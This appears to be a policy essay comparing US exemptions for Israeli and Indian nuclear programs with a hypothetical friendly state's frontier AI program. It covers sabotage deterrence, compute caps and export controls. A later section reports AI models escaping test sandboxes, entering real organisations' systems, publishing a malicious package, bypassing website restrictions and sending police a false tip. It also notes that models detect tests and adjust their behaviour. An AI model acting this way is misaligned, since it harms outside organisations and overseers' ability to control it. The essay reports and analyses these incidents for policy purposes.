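The 1970s fit the critics' prediction best. Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* lists five NPT members that were developing the means to build a bomb in those years: Iran, Iraq, Libya, South Korea and Taiwan. Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan, which were outside the treaty at the time, also had programs. But the Israeli bargain probably did not cause most of these programs. It was secret, so other governments could react to rumors of an Israeli bomb but not to Washington's decision to tolerate it. South Korea was worried about American troop withdrawals, and Pakistan about India. Iraq and Libya had more reason to care about Israel, but they would have had the same reason if Washington had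 kept pressing Israel and failed.

The period since 2008 fits the critics' prediction poorly. The number of nuclear-armed states has not changed since North Korea's first test in 2006. About 90 countries had the Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2008, and more than 140 do now. China's reactor sales to Pakistan are the clearest setback for the rules, but China had started selling them before the Indian exemption.

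The record supports the supporters' prediction no better. Israel did act against other countries' programs, bombing reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. But it was protecting itself and would probably have done the same whatever Washington had said about Dimona. It may also have offered missiles to South Africa, which would count against the prediction. India voted to report Iran to the Security Council in 2006, but only after American pressure, and it had already been fairly careful with its nuclear exports before the deal.

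### How one violation leads to another

Kaplow's study explains how one breach of the treaty could lead to others. A government that gives up the bomb usually wants others to do the same. In 1962 the UN Secretary-General asked governments what it would take for them to renounce nuclear weapons, and most of the 62 that replied said their neighbors would have to renounce them too. Governments cannot see everything their neighbors are doing, so they judge partly by how well members have complied with the treaty so far.

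Each government has its own threshold. Suppose one will stay non-nuclear only while it believes that at least 95 of every 100 treaty members are complying. If new discoveries lower its estimate from 97 to 94, it starts a program, which may push another government's estimate below its threshold. Good news can have the opposite effect. Kaplow points to the 1990s, when South Africa disarmed, Argentina and Brazil ended their programs, and 51 countries joined the treaty. No country started a weapons program in that decade.

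To test the idea, Kaplow recorded which NPT members, other than the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, had weapons programs in each year from 1968 to 2010. The main explanatory measure was the change in the number of violators over the previous three years. In the three simpler models its coefficient is between 0.64 and 0.74, so one additional violator roughly doubles the odds that a given member has a program. If a member's chance of having one was 1 percent, one more violator would raise it to about 2 percent, and three more to about 8 percent.

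The link remains when the models control for income, access to nuclear technology, recent wars, rivals and alliances. It is not statistically significant when inspections are weak, but it can be large once at least a quarter of members accept robust inspections. This fits the theory, because a clean record is not reassuring without inspections.

The estimate has some weaknesses. Kaplow dates programs by when they began, although many were secret, so Libya's counts from 1970 and Syria's from 2001, years before most governments could have reacted to them. Also, if the count includes the country whose behavior it is meant to explain, that country worsens the trend by starting a program, so part of the link is built in.

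The study also counts violations only by treaty members. Israel and India never joined, so neither their arsenals nor Washington's tolerance of them affects the measure. A control for having a rival that has or is seeking the bomb comes closest to capturing such arsenals, and it is not statistically significant in any model. With so few programs to study, a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Kaplow's finding therefore supports the general fear that breaches spread, but it applies more directly to excusing a member that cheats than to excusing a state that never signed.

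Countries do not always react to nuclear tests as they warn they will. In the NPT's early years, Japanese officials warned Washington that further tests by India or others could lead Japan to seek a bomb. India tested in 1974, but Japan ratified the treaty two years later, having decided that American protection served it better.

### The programs that sanctions may have prevented

Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, gives more weight to the fear of American punishment. The article combines a statistical study of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a new dataset on American sanctions. It supports the argument Miller later made in *Stopping the Bomb* that sanctions rarely end a program already under way but deter governments from starting one.

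Nicholas Miller of Brown University reports that nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple in the following decades. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), concludes that the deterrent effect of sanctions largely accounts for the decline. Miller dates this effect from the late 1970s, when Congress wrote sanctions into law. The governments that still went ahead depended little on the United States and so had little to lose.

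Exceptions ought to weaken this kind of deterrence, as they do in Verdier's model. Pakistan is a better test than Israel or India because Washington suspended sanctions on it in 1981, soon after the laws took effect. If the suspension had badly damaged the threat, other countries that relied on the United States should have started programs over the next few years. Kaplow's data show new programs in the 1980s in Iran, North Korea, Romania and Yugoslavia, none of which was an American ally. Taiwan continued some secret work but gave in when Washington confronted it in 1988. Perhaps American allies understood that Washington had made an exception for Pakistan because of the war in Afghanistan, and that they had nothing similar to offer.

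Other developments could explain why so few programs began after the 1970s. In *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Julia Macdonald notes that exporters were tightening their controls at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of sanctions. Matthew Fuhrmann suspects that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 partly reflects the influence of the NPT, although the results look similar with or without treaty membership in the models. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* emphasizes cooperation between Washington and Moscow, which made sanctions harder to escape.

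Security guarantees further complicate this judgment. A country under American protection has less need for a bomb, but countries in danger are the most likely to seek protection. In Kaplow's models, members with a nuclear-armed ally were more likely to have a weapons program than members without one. The models probably do not fully capture how threatened these countries felt, so this result does not mean that guarantees cause proliferation.

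Kaplow counts 16 states with an active nuclear weapons program since 1968, apart from the five recognized nuclear powers, and there have been only a few major exceptions to the rules. With so few cases, no statistical method can separate the effect of the exceptions from everything else that changed at the same time.

American pressure may even have hidden the damage the exceptions did. Miller argues that more countries reacted to China's 1964 nuclear test than scholars had recognized. Only India built an arsenal, partly because Washington worked to stop the others. An exception could likewise make other countries want the bomb without increasing the number that have it, if Washington responded by pressing them harder.

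### Israel at the review conferences

The diplomatic effects are easier to trace. When NPT members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, they also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear Abolition, a campaign website, describes the resolution as part of the political deal that made the extension possible. But such a zone would require Israel, which was not part of that deal, to disarm.

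Arab governments have pressed for the zone ever since. At the 2005 review conference, which failed, Egypt blocked the draft agenda because it left out the previous conference's results, including promises on disarmament, according to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy. Egypt and Iran also pointed out that Israel was the only country in the region that had not joined the treaty.

In 2010 the United States and Egypt privately negotiated steps to carry out the 1995 resolution, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016) credits their deal with making a consensus document possible. Members agreed to hold a conference on the zone in 2012, but it never took place.

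In 2015, the United States and Britain rejected an "arbitrary" deadline for a conference on the zone, and Canada objected to a process that did not include Israel, according to a news report carried by 1619 Education. Iran's delegate accused Washington and London of protecting a country outside the treaty. Rauf's *The 2015 Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference* records that members had also argued about disarmament, but *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) identifies the zone as the issue on which the United States blocked agreement in 2015. This is the clearest case in which protecting Israel harmed the treaty, because Washington gave up an agreed document among about 190 countries to avoid a process that Israel opposed.

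Arab states then took the proposal to the UN General Assembly. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces the 2018 text that asked the Secretary-General to convene a conference on the zone by the end of 2019. The conference now meets annually. AmeriNews reports that some Arab diplomats fear other NPT members treat these meetings as a substitute for acting on the 1995 resolution.

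The 2022 conference failed because Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, a dispute in which Israel had no part. Israel mattered again in 2026, but less directly. The last major dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Flatoff and Kimball write that the Americans insisted on it. Iran refused, and complained that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text to the members.

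*Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия* (Chernenko, 2026) reports that Andrei Belousov, who led the Russian delegation, blamed American and Israeli actions, among other causes. Iran's failure to cooperate with inspectors was at least as important. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an observer's account of the final day, adds that several other disagreements could have blocked the draft. By then the draft had lost so much of its content that many of the treaty's usual supporters no longer cared much whether it passed.

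Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that review conferences should avoid focusing on regional issues, because a single such issue blocked agreement in 2015, 2022 and 2026. That is sensible advice for getting a document adopted, but Arab governments can fairly reply that they accepted a permanent treaty together with a promise about their region, and that members have not kept the promise.

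The James Martin Center lists India's exemption among the strains on the treaty before 2010, along with North Korea's tests and Iran's hidden nuclear work, but the exemption was not the main obstacle at any of the three conferences.

### Governments that cited Israel or India

Egypt is the best example of a government that has refused new obligations because of Israel. It has declined to accept the Additional Protocol or join the treaty banning chemical weapons while Israel remains outside the NPT. Egypt mainly objects to Israel's arsenal, which existed before Nixon met Meir, so it might well have refused even if Washington had never stopped pressing Israel. But American policy also seems to matter to Egypt. In 2010 Egypt settled for a plan to hold a conference, which did not reduce Israel's arsenal but committed Washington to discussing the subject.

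Iran is weaker evidence that the exceptions weakened the rules. Miller and Scheinman reported that Iranians across the political spectrum opposed giving up their country's nuclear effort without some concession from Israel. But they also traced Iran's ambitions back to the Shah and gave other reasons for them, including national status, concern about Iraq's future and Pakistan's bomb. Iran would probably have wanted the option of a weapon anyway.

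Pakistan has blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material, citing India's exemption and the uranium that the exemption could free for weapons. But Miller and Scheinman wrote before the Indian deal that Pakistan opposed such a treaty because its own stock of bomb material was much smaller than India's. The exemption did not create Pakistan's objection, though it gave Pakistan a better argument and perhaps made it more determined.

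### Legitimacy and compliance

The evidence that the exceptions made the NPT seem less fair to its members is much stronger than the evidence that they led members to break it. Members have complained about Israel's position at review conferences for decades, and Washington had to make a concession in 2010 to keep the dispute from blocking agreement. But no known weapons program began because Washington excused Israel or India.

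Even the loss of legitimacy has causes other than the exceptions. Many governments left the 2026 conference angry mainly because the five recognized nuclear powers had removed specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds that members still voice strong support for the treaty but do too little to carry it out. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded members that their legal obligations remain in force, according to the United Nations record.

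Elbahtimy thinks such reassurance misses the point, because a treaty also depends on its political authority and on members' willingness to keep supporting it. Governments that consider the NPT unfair can refuse new inspections or do less to help when another member cheats, even if they never build a bomb. This damage could build up for years without changing the number of nuclear-armed states. Egypt's refusals are an example, although the wide acceptance of the Additional Protocol suggests that few governments have done the same.

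### Will there still be nine?

At the Harvard event on 15 April 2026, Allison bet that the number of nuclear-armed states would no longer be nine at the end of the next decade. He said that more countries now have rational grounds to consider a bomb, because they doubt American protection and have watched the United States and Israel attack Iran. He believes Washington would not have attacked if Iran had been nuclear-armed like North Korea.

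Matthew Bunn, also of Harvard, bet that the number would stay the same. He agreed that the war had made Iran want a bomb more, and thought Iran was more likely to get one within a decade than it had been a year earlier. But a country seeking a bomb faces large obstacles. If it violates the treaty, it can lose its supplies of nuclear material and face American sanctions, and enriching uranium may provoke an attack. A few warheads are also not much of a deterrent until the country can deliver them and protect them from a first strike.

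The two mostly agree about why countries might want the bomb but disagree about whether the drawbacks will keep deterring them. As Russia Matters reports them, neither argument relies on the exceptions for Israel and India. Those exceptions could still make Allison's point more persuasive to other governments, because Israel, which stayed outside the treaty and kept its weapons, helped attack a member that had none. But an ally that loses faith in American protection could want a bomb without any Israeli or Indian precedent, so a tenth nuclear state would not by itself prove the critics right. Stronger evidence would be a friendly government starting a program because it expected Washington to excuse it.

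## Testing whether a friendly owner makes frontier AI safer

Washington could tolerate Israeli and Indian nuclear weapons partly because it did not expect either country to use them against the United States. A nuclear weapon does nothing until its owner decides to use it, so most of the danger depends on who the owner is. A frontier AI system can also cause harm that its owner never chose. The greater the share of AI's danger that comes from such harm, the weaker the case for tolerating a program because its owner is friendly.

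### How the threat of sabotage would work

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to disable a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack.

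The three most want to deter an "intelligence recursion," meaning AI research that runs without human researchers. They do not propose attacking every data center. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would complete a decade of AI development in a year. Their owner might then reach superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, before rivals could respond. The owner might then be able to locate an enemy's missile submarines or build a reliable missile defense, and so escape nuclear deterrence.

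Rivals would have reason to fear such a project because its owner could use the AI to dominate them or could lose control of it, which could endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think that in an unrestrained recursion, losing control is "highly likely and the default." An owner's good intentions can ease the fear of domination, but not the fear of lost control. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that if a state began a recursion, "even allies would justifiably be gravely concerned."

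A state sabotaging the project would start by spying on it, then covertly use hackers or insiders to degrade its training runs, and then openly launch cyberattacks on its cooling or power systems. Missile strikes on data centers and wider hostilities would come last, though Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes would probably be unnecessary. They want states to make clear in advance what would provoke each step, to build large data centers far from cities, and to accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

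In their view, the basic threat already exists without a treaty because large AI projects are so hard to protect. Building a data center deep underground could take three to five times as long as a normal one, and hackers and insiders could still get in.

### The objections and the reply

The threat depends on states seeing what their rivals are doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they often cannot. Chips and data centers are easy to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model built with much less money and equipment than its American competitors. A state could miss a breakthrough like that, or mistake a national cloud-computing project for a race to superintelligence and attack it. Spying on a rival can also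 give a state the secrets it needs to overtake that rival.

Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that AI companies automate their research gradually, so a state could expand in small steps without giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, worries instead that recursive self-improvement could finish within days or weeks.

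War is another risk. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, warn that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early. They add that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, since a state loses about as much by abandoning its project as by having a rival sabotage it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years. To defend vague red lines, they point out that the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. They also argue that sabotage can be useful even if it does not stop a project, because the owner has to spend money on protection instead of research.

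The reply is convincing about ambiguity, at least for two powers that already watch each other closely. It does less to answer Arnold, because it relies on inspection methods that are still at an early stage. Delaney estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that the threat of sabotage would delay American AI by six months or more. That figure multiplies three guesses:

- a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence;
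- a 60 percent chance that China would then sabotage American projects enough to cause such a delay;
- a 60 percent chance that Washington would then back down.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looked harmless. They think either country might take that risk if the other's AI was visibly improving itself. Some RAND researchers would rely less on threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and reassurance.

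### Five dangers compared

A great power has to decide whether a friend's project is dangerous enough to oppose, whatever method of enforcement it chooses. The table estimates how much an owner's goodwill toward that power reduces each kind of danger.

| Danger | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate use | A great deal | A great deal for the government's own use, little for use by customers |
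| Coercion | Fairly well | Fairly well, but less as the owner's lead grows |
| Accident or loss of control | Little, though a warhead takes no action of its own | Little |
| Theft and copying | Little, though a thief still needs bomb material | Little, and a thief gets a finished product |
| Provoking others | Not at all | Not at all, and may make it worse |

### Deliberate use and coercion

An owner's friendship with Washington does most to reduce the risk of a deliberate attack on the United States. Washington has little reason to fear a British or French nuclear strike, and a friendly government is just as unlikely to use an AI cyberweapon against the United States. That friendship protects other countries less. Kissinger, for example, thought Israel was unusually likely to use its nuclear weapons, despite its friendship with Washington.

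Governments restrict nuclear weapons to their militaries, but AI companies sell the public access to their models. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that terrorists could use capable models to design pathogens or attack power grids. A government's friendliness is weak evidence about who its AI companies' customers are.

A state's friendliness may also reveal little about its companies. Anthropic, an American AI developer, refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its Claude models, citing the risks of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to it-daily's *AI safety controls become transparent*, the Pentagon then classified the company as a supply-chain risk, and the dispute went to federal court. Where private companies build the most capable systems, an outside power has to judge the companies as well as the government.

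Coercion is harder to assess because it depends on how far ahead the owner gets. A friendly state with a small nuclear arsenal can resist pressure from a great power but cannot dominate it, whereas the only state with superintelligence might no longer need anyone's approval. Delaney doubts that any promise the United States made beforehand would bind it afterward, because the usual forms of international pressure would no longer work.

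The same would be true of a friendly entrant, a state on good terms with the enforcing power that starts its own frontier AI program. Its goodwill today is weak evidence of how it would behave once it no longer needed friends. Delaney considers building the promise into the AI as one remedy. The AI would have to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and it would have to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. Governments might not want to accept such strict limits on themselves. For now this danger is remote for most friendly entrants, because they would start well behind the United States and China.

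### Accident and loss of control

Developers train AI models partly by rewarding the behavior they want. As Rendall and colleagues explain, many different goals can lead a model to behave in the same rewarded way, so developers do not know which goal it has learned. It may behave differently in use than it did in training. Recent models can also often detect tests, and sometimes adjust their behavior. These problems do not depend on whether the developer's government is friendly to other countries.

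In 2026 AI models harmed outsiders several times without anyone intending it. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that models had entered the systems of three real organizations. The models' task was to break into the networks of fictional companies. Their instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

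One of the three models obtained login credentials, reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data, and continued even after recognizing that the system was real. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. The third stopped once it recognized that its target was real. Anthropic reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, that the first search missed.

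Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, part of a friendly government, had a similar experience when they gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model a hacking exercise with its usual cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately left on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

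In October Anthropic reported milder problems, some of them on websites run by American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
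- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits on a web tool.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case in which a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The White House directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

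None of this comes close to the loss of control that MAIM aims to prevent. Anthropic considered the first three break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, in which a model's goals differ from what its developers intended. It saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. But the incidents show that a developer can harm outsiders through mistakes it discovers months later, even if neither the company nor its government wishes anyone harm. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies to AI the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents," which holds that some complex systems will occasionally fail even when people run them carefully.

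A friendly owner reduces the danger less when loss of control is more likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that any owner has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its system. If it keeps control, a hostile owner has a 30 percent chance of using the system against others, and a friendly one has a 2 percent chance. The total chance of either outcome is 37 percent with the hostile owner and about 12 percent with the friendly one, a reduction of about two-thirds. If the project is instead unrestrained recursive self-improvement with a 60 percent chance of lost control, the total falls only from 72 percent to about 61 percent.

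The risk also grows with the number of projects. If five friendly states each ran a project with an independent 10 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 41 percent.

Nobody knows the real probabilities. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who concluded that the evidence did not justify extreme confidence either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large threat to humanity's survival or that they pose none.

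### Theft and copying

The Khan network showed that a friend's nuclear technology can leak, but the network's customers still had to build plants and produce bomb material. An AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a computer file, and a thief who copies it has the finished model without having to train it. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI labs "remarkably lax." A friendly state's new program could be an easier target than an established American company, and its friendliness to Washington would not deter a thief.

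Rivals can also learn from a model without breaking in. In June 2026, Anthropic restricted use of its Fable 5 model for building other frontier models. The Next Web (2026) reported that experts expected the limits to hinder Chinese developers who wanted to use the model to speed up their own work.

A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation. A company that sells access to a strong model therefore gives others a chance to copy some of the model's abilities. A friendly entrant that sold such access would give them another model to copy from.

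Some owners publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download and modify the models. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, has done this with its Kimi models, and Arnold notes in AI Frontiers that leading Chinese companies increasingly release open models. A friendly state's company might do the same for commercial reasons or because it believes in open software, without meaning any harm to Washington.

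A country that copies a model still needs enough computing power to use it. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, partly by using chips that report their own location. A friendly government cannot recover a model that has already been copied abroad, but it could help by keeping track of the chips on its territory.

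### Provoking others

Whether a state counts as friendly depends on who is judging, and China would not see an American ally as a friend. Egypt worried about Israel's nuclear arsenal no matter how much the United States trusted Israel. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the same of AI. They write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. China would have as much reason to doubt a promise from Britain or Japan, and might treat an allied project as an extension of the American one.

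American approval would therefore not protect a friendly state's project. Under MAIM, a project risks sabotage if any rival finds it unacceptable. A friend without nuclear weapons would also lack the deterrent that Rendall and colleagues think makes China and the United States reluctant to attack each other. If Washington extended its own protection to the friend's data centers, it would also take on the friend's confrontation with Beijing.

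A friendly project could also make China more determined to compete. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge Washington not to provoke it into doing so. Several allied projects advancing at once could look to China like a race, even if each government considered its own project independent.

### Why the owner still matters

The chances of an accident or theft depend partly on what the owner does, and friendliness may help predict how owners differ.

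AI projects differ in ambition. A state that wants AI for its hospitals and tax offices has no need to start a process in which AI recursively improves itself. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10 percent rather than fall behind a rival. A friend that trusts American protection has less reason to take that risk than an adversary that expects to be dominated if it loses. If so, friendliness lowers the risk of losing control of AI by making the most dangerous kind of project less likely.

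Friendly and rival governments also differ in how they would use a system they controlled. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government impossible to remove. Citizens of a democracy with independent courts have more protection against that, which also benefits neighboring countries. A friendly government can also accept American help in protecting its labs and share what it learns about attempted thefts, which a rival would not do.

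The best evidence for this view is that some owners do stop work when they find a problem. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs that its models had reached the internet. It later also paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Governments can also make a company stop offering its models. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export-control directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check whether their foreign employees could still access the models. More than a hundred technology executives asked the US government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

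This restraint has limits. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed or paused some training and releases, but that neither was stopping. The US government could also direct Anthropic because the company is subject to American law. To influence a company in a friendly country, it would have to persuade or pressure that country's government, as it did over South Korea's plutonium plant. Even so, a friendly country that depends on American chips and protection is more likely to agree than a rival.

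The harder problem is that a friendly state may not be a cautious one. Israel was friendly to the United States and still hid its reprocessing plant from American visitors. In AI, Arnold thinks that labs in the United States and allied Western countries are probably much easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, so a friend's lab may be more likely than a rival's to have a model stolen. An enforcing power that judged safety by friendliness would be too lenient with a careless ally.

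A friendly owner is less likely to attack or coerce the enforcing power, and inspections and requests to stop are more likely to succeed. Friendliness does little to prevent copying or change how rivals react, and it makes loss of control less likely only if the owner is also careful or has modest aims. Deliberate use and coercion make up most of the danger to an enforcing power from a nuclear weapon, but they could be the smaller part of the danger from an AI system that does its own research.

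## Applying the steps to a friendly AI entrant

Suppose a country on good terms with Washington announces a frontier AI program. The country makes no advanced chips, so a state-owned company will import 100,000 of them from the United States in five equal batches and install them in a new 200-megawatt data center. The company will then train a model meant to match the best American ones. If that succeeds, it will expand the site to one gigawatt.

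Suppose also that Washington has adopted a policy like MAIM and has warned every state against runaway AI research. In reality, no such deterrence regime was in force in December 2026, so Washington's existing agreements with friendly states do not grant exemptions from one. They relax export controls, encourage investment or state shared principles, but their terms still show what a friendly entrant could expect to get.

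### What outsiders could see

A 200-megawatt data center is hard to hide, and this one has been announced. Chip orders and electricity contracts would reveal its size, much as purchases of heavy water and uranium hinted at the size of Dimona. Washington would also know more at the start than it did in 1960, because American companies would be selling the equipment.

It would be harder to tell what the chips were doing, because the same machines can train a model, serve customers or run AI systems that do research. The company could also rent extra computing power abroad.

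The number of chips does allow a rough estimate of how long a training run would take. Consider a run of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a hundred times the level above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Developers might get 40 percent of that in practice, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. For 100,000 chips:

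100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days

With 500,000 chips the run would take about 58 days. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the same 16-bit arithmetic, which would cut the two figures to 129 and 26 days. Training in less precise 8-bit arithmetic can roughly halve them again.

The table applies the B200 figure to sites in the Gulf, assuming each chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling.

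| Site | Power | Chips | Days for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest expansion by Humain, Saudi Arabia | 84 MW | 42,000 | 306 |
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | 100,000 | 129 |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 GW | 500,000 | 26 |
| Planned UAE–US campus, complete | 5 GW | 2.5 million | 5 |

These are minimum times, since operators rarely devote a whole site to one run. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), 50 of Humain's 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. The remaining 34 would need about two years for the same run. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in October 2026 that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE should start operating by the end of the year. Stargate UAE is part of a five-gigawatt campus that the U.S. and UAE governments agreed to in 2025. The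 U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such project outside the United States.

### What a cap on capacity buys

Washington could ask the entrant to stay at its declared size, which would mainly give evaluators and Washington more time. If outside evaluators tested the model after each quarter of the training run, they would have about a month between tests if the entrant used 100,000 B200s and less than a week if it used 500,000. Washington would also have longer to react if the entrant expelled the evaluators halfway through.

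The agreement should state the cap in operations per second at a specified numerical precision, because a cap of 100,000 chips would let the company more than double its capacity by replacing H100s with B200s.

Even a well-written cap becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, which is roughly the recent pace, a run that takes 129 days now would take 43 days in a year and 14 the year after. Keeping the original delay would require lowering the cap by two-thirds every year, which few governments would accept for a site they had just paid for.

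A cap on training capacity also does little to limit how many copies of a finished model the entrant can run. Suppose a model needs 10¹² operations to write each token (a word or part of a word), and the company gets 10 percent of the chips' peak speed, since generating text uses them less efficiently than training. The capped site could then run 225,000 copies at once, each writing 100 tokens a second. Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter runaway AI research, which they imagined being done by 10,000 faster copies. A site that takes months to train a frontier model could therefore be big enough to automate AI research with a model that someone else had trained. That risk needs a separate rule about what the entrant's AI systems may do.

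### When the leverage runs out

Washington has the most leverage before it delivers the chips, as it did with Israel before it delivered the Phantoms. Each delivery then reduces that leverage, and the early deliveries reduce it most. With only the first batch of 20,000 B200s, the entrant would need 643 days for the training run. The second batch cuts that to 322 days, the third to 214, the fourth to 161 and the fifth to 129. Stopping deliveries after the first batch would therefore delay the model by more than a year, but stopping after the fourth would delay it by only a month. Once training is finished, the entrant has the weights and can run the model on far fewer chips. Washington should therefore settle its conditions before it ships anything.

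American law provides a way to apply this pressure, but only to some countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted a rule requiring a license to export the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. That May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. According to *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), by the American law firm Covington, the government never formally repealed it. In practice the Commerce Department requires licenses for exports to China, Saudi Arabia and some other countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. An entrant in the Gulf would probably need a license, while one in Western Europe would not unless Washington started enforcing the worldwide rule again.

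Dependence on American chips can also push a country to look elsewhere. Hancock (2026) writes in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* that the Gulf states have bet heavily on Nvidia and that turmoil at the company could complicate their plans. An entrant that loses its supply could turn to a Chinese supplier, whether it lost the supply for commercial reasons or as a punishment.

### An exemption that already exists for chips

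The entrant has announced its program and needs American companies to supply it, so a secret understanding would achieve little. The closest model for a public exemption is a July 2026 rule for the United Arab Emirates, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It moved the country into a group of close partners and lifted the license requirement on advanced chips for these buyers:

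- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned companies;
- two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42;
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

Other companies in the UAE can apply, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the State Department and the White House.

Like the Indian exemption, the rule favors a country outside the usual regimes. Freifeld (2026) reports in the Reuters article *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only member of the group outside the multilateral export control regimes. The Commerce Department justified the change by citing the UAE's export controls, its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States and its help in the war with Iran. Most of these are reasons to reward a friend and have little bearing on how safely G42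 would develop a powerful model.

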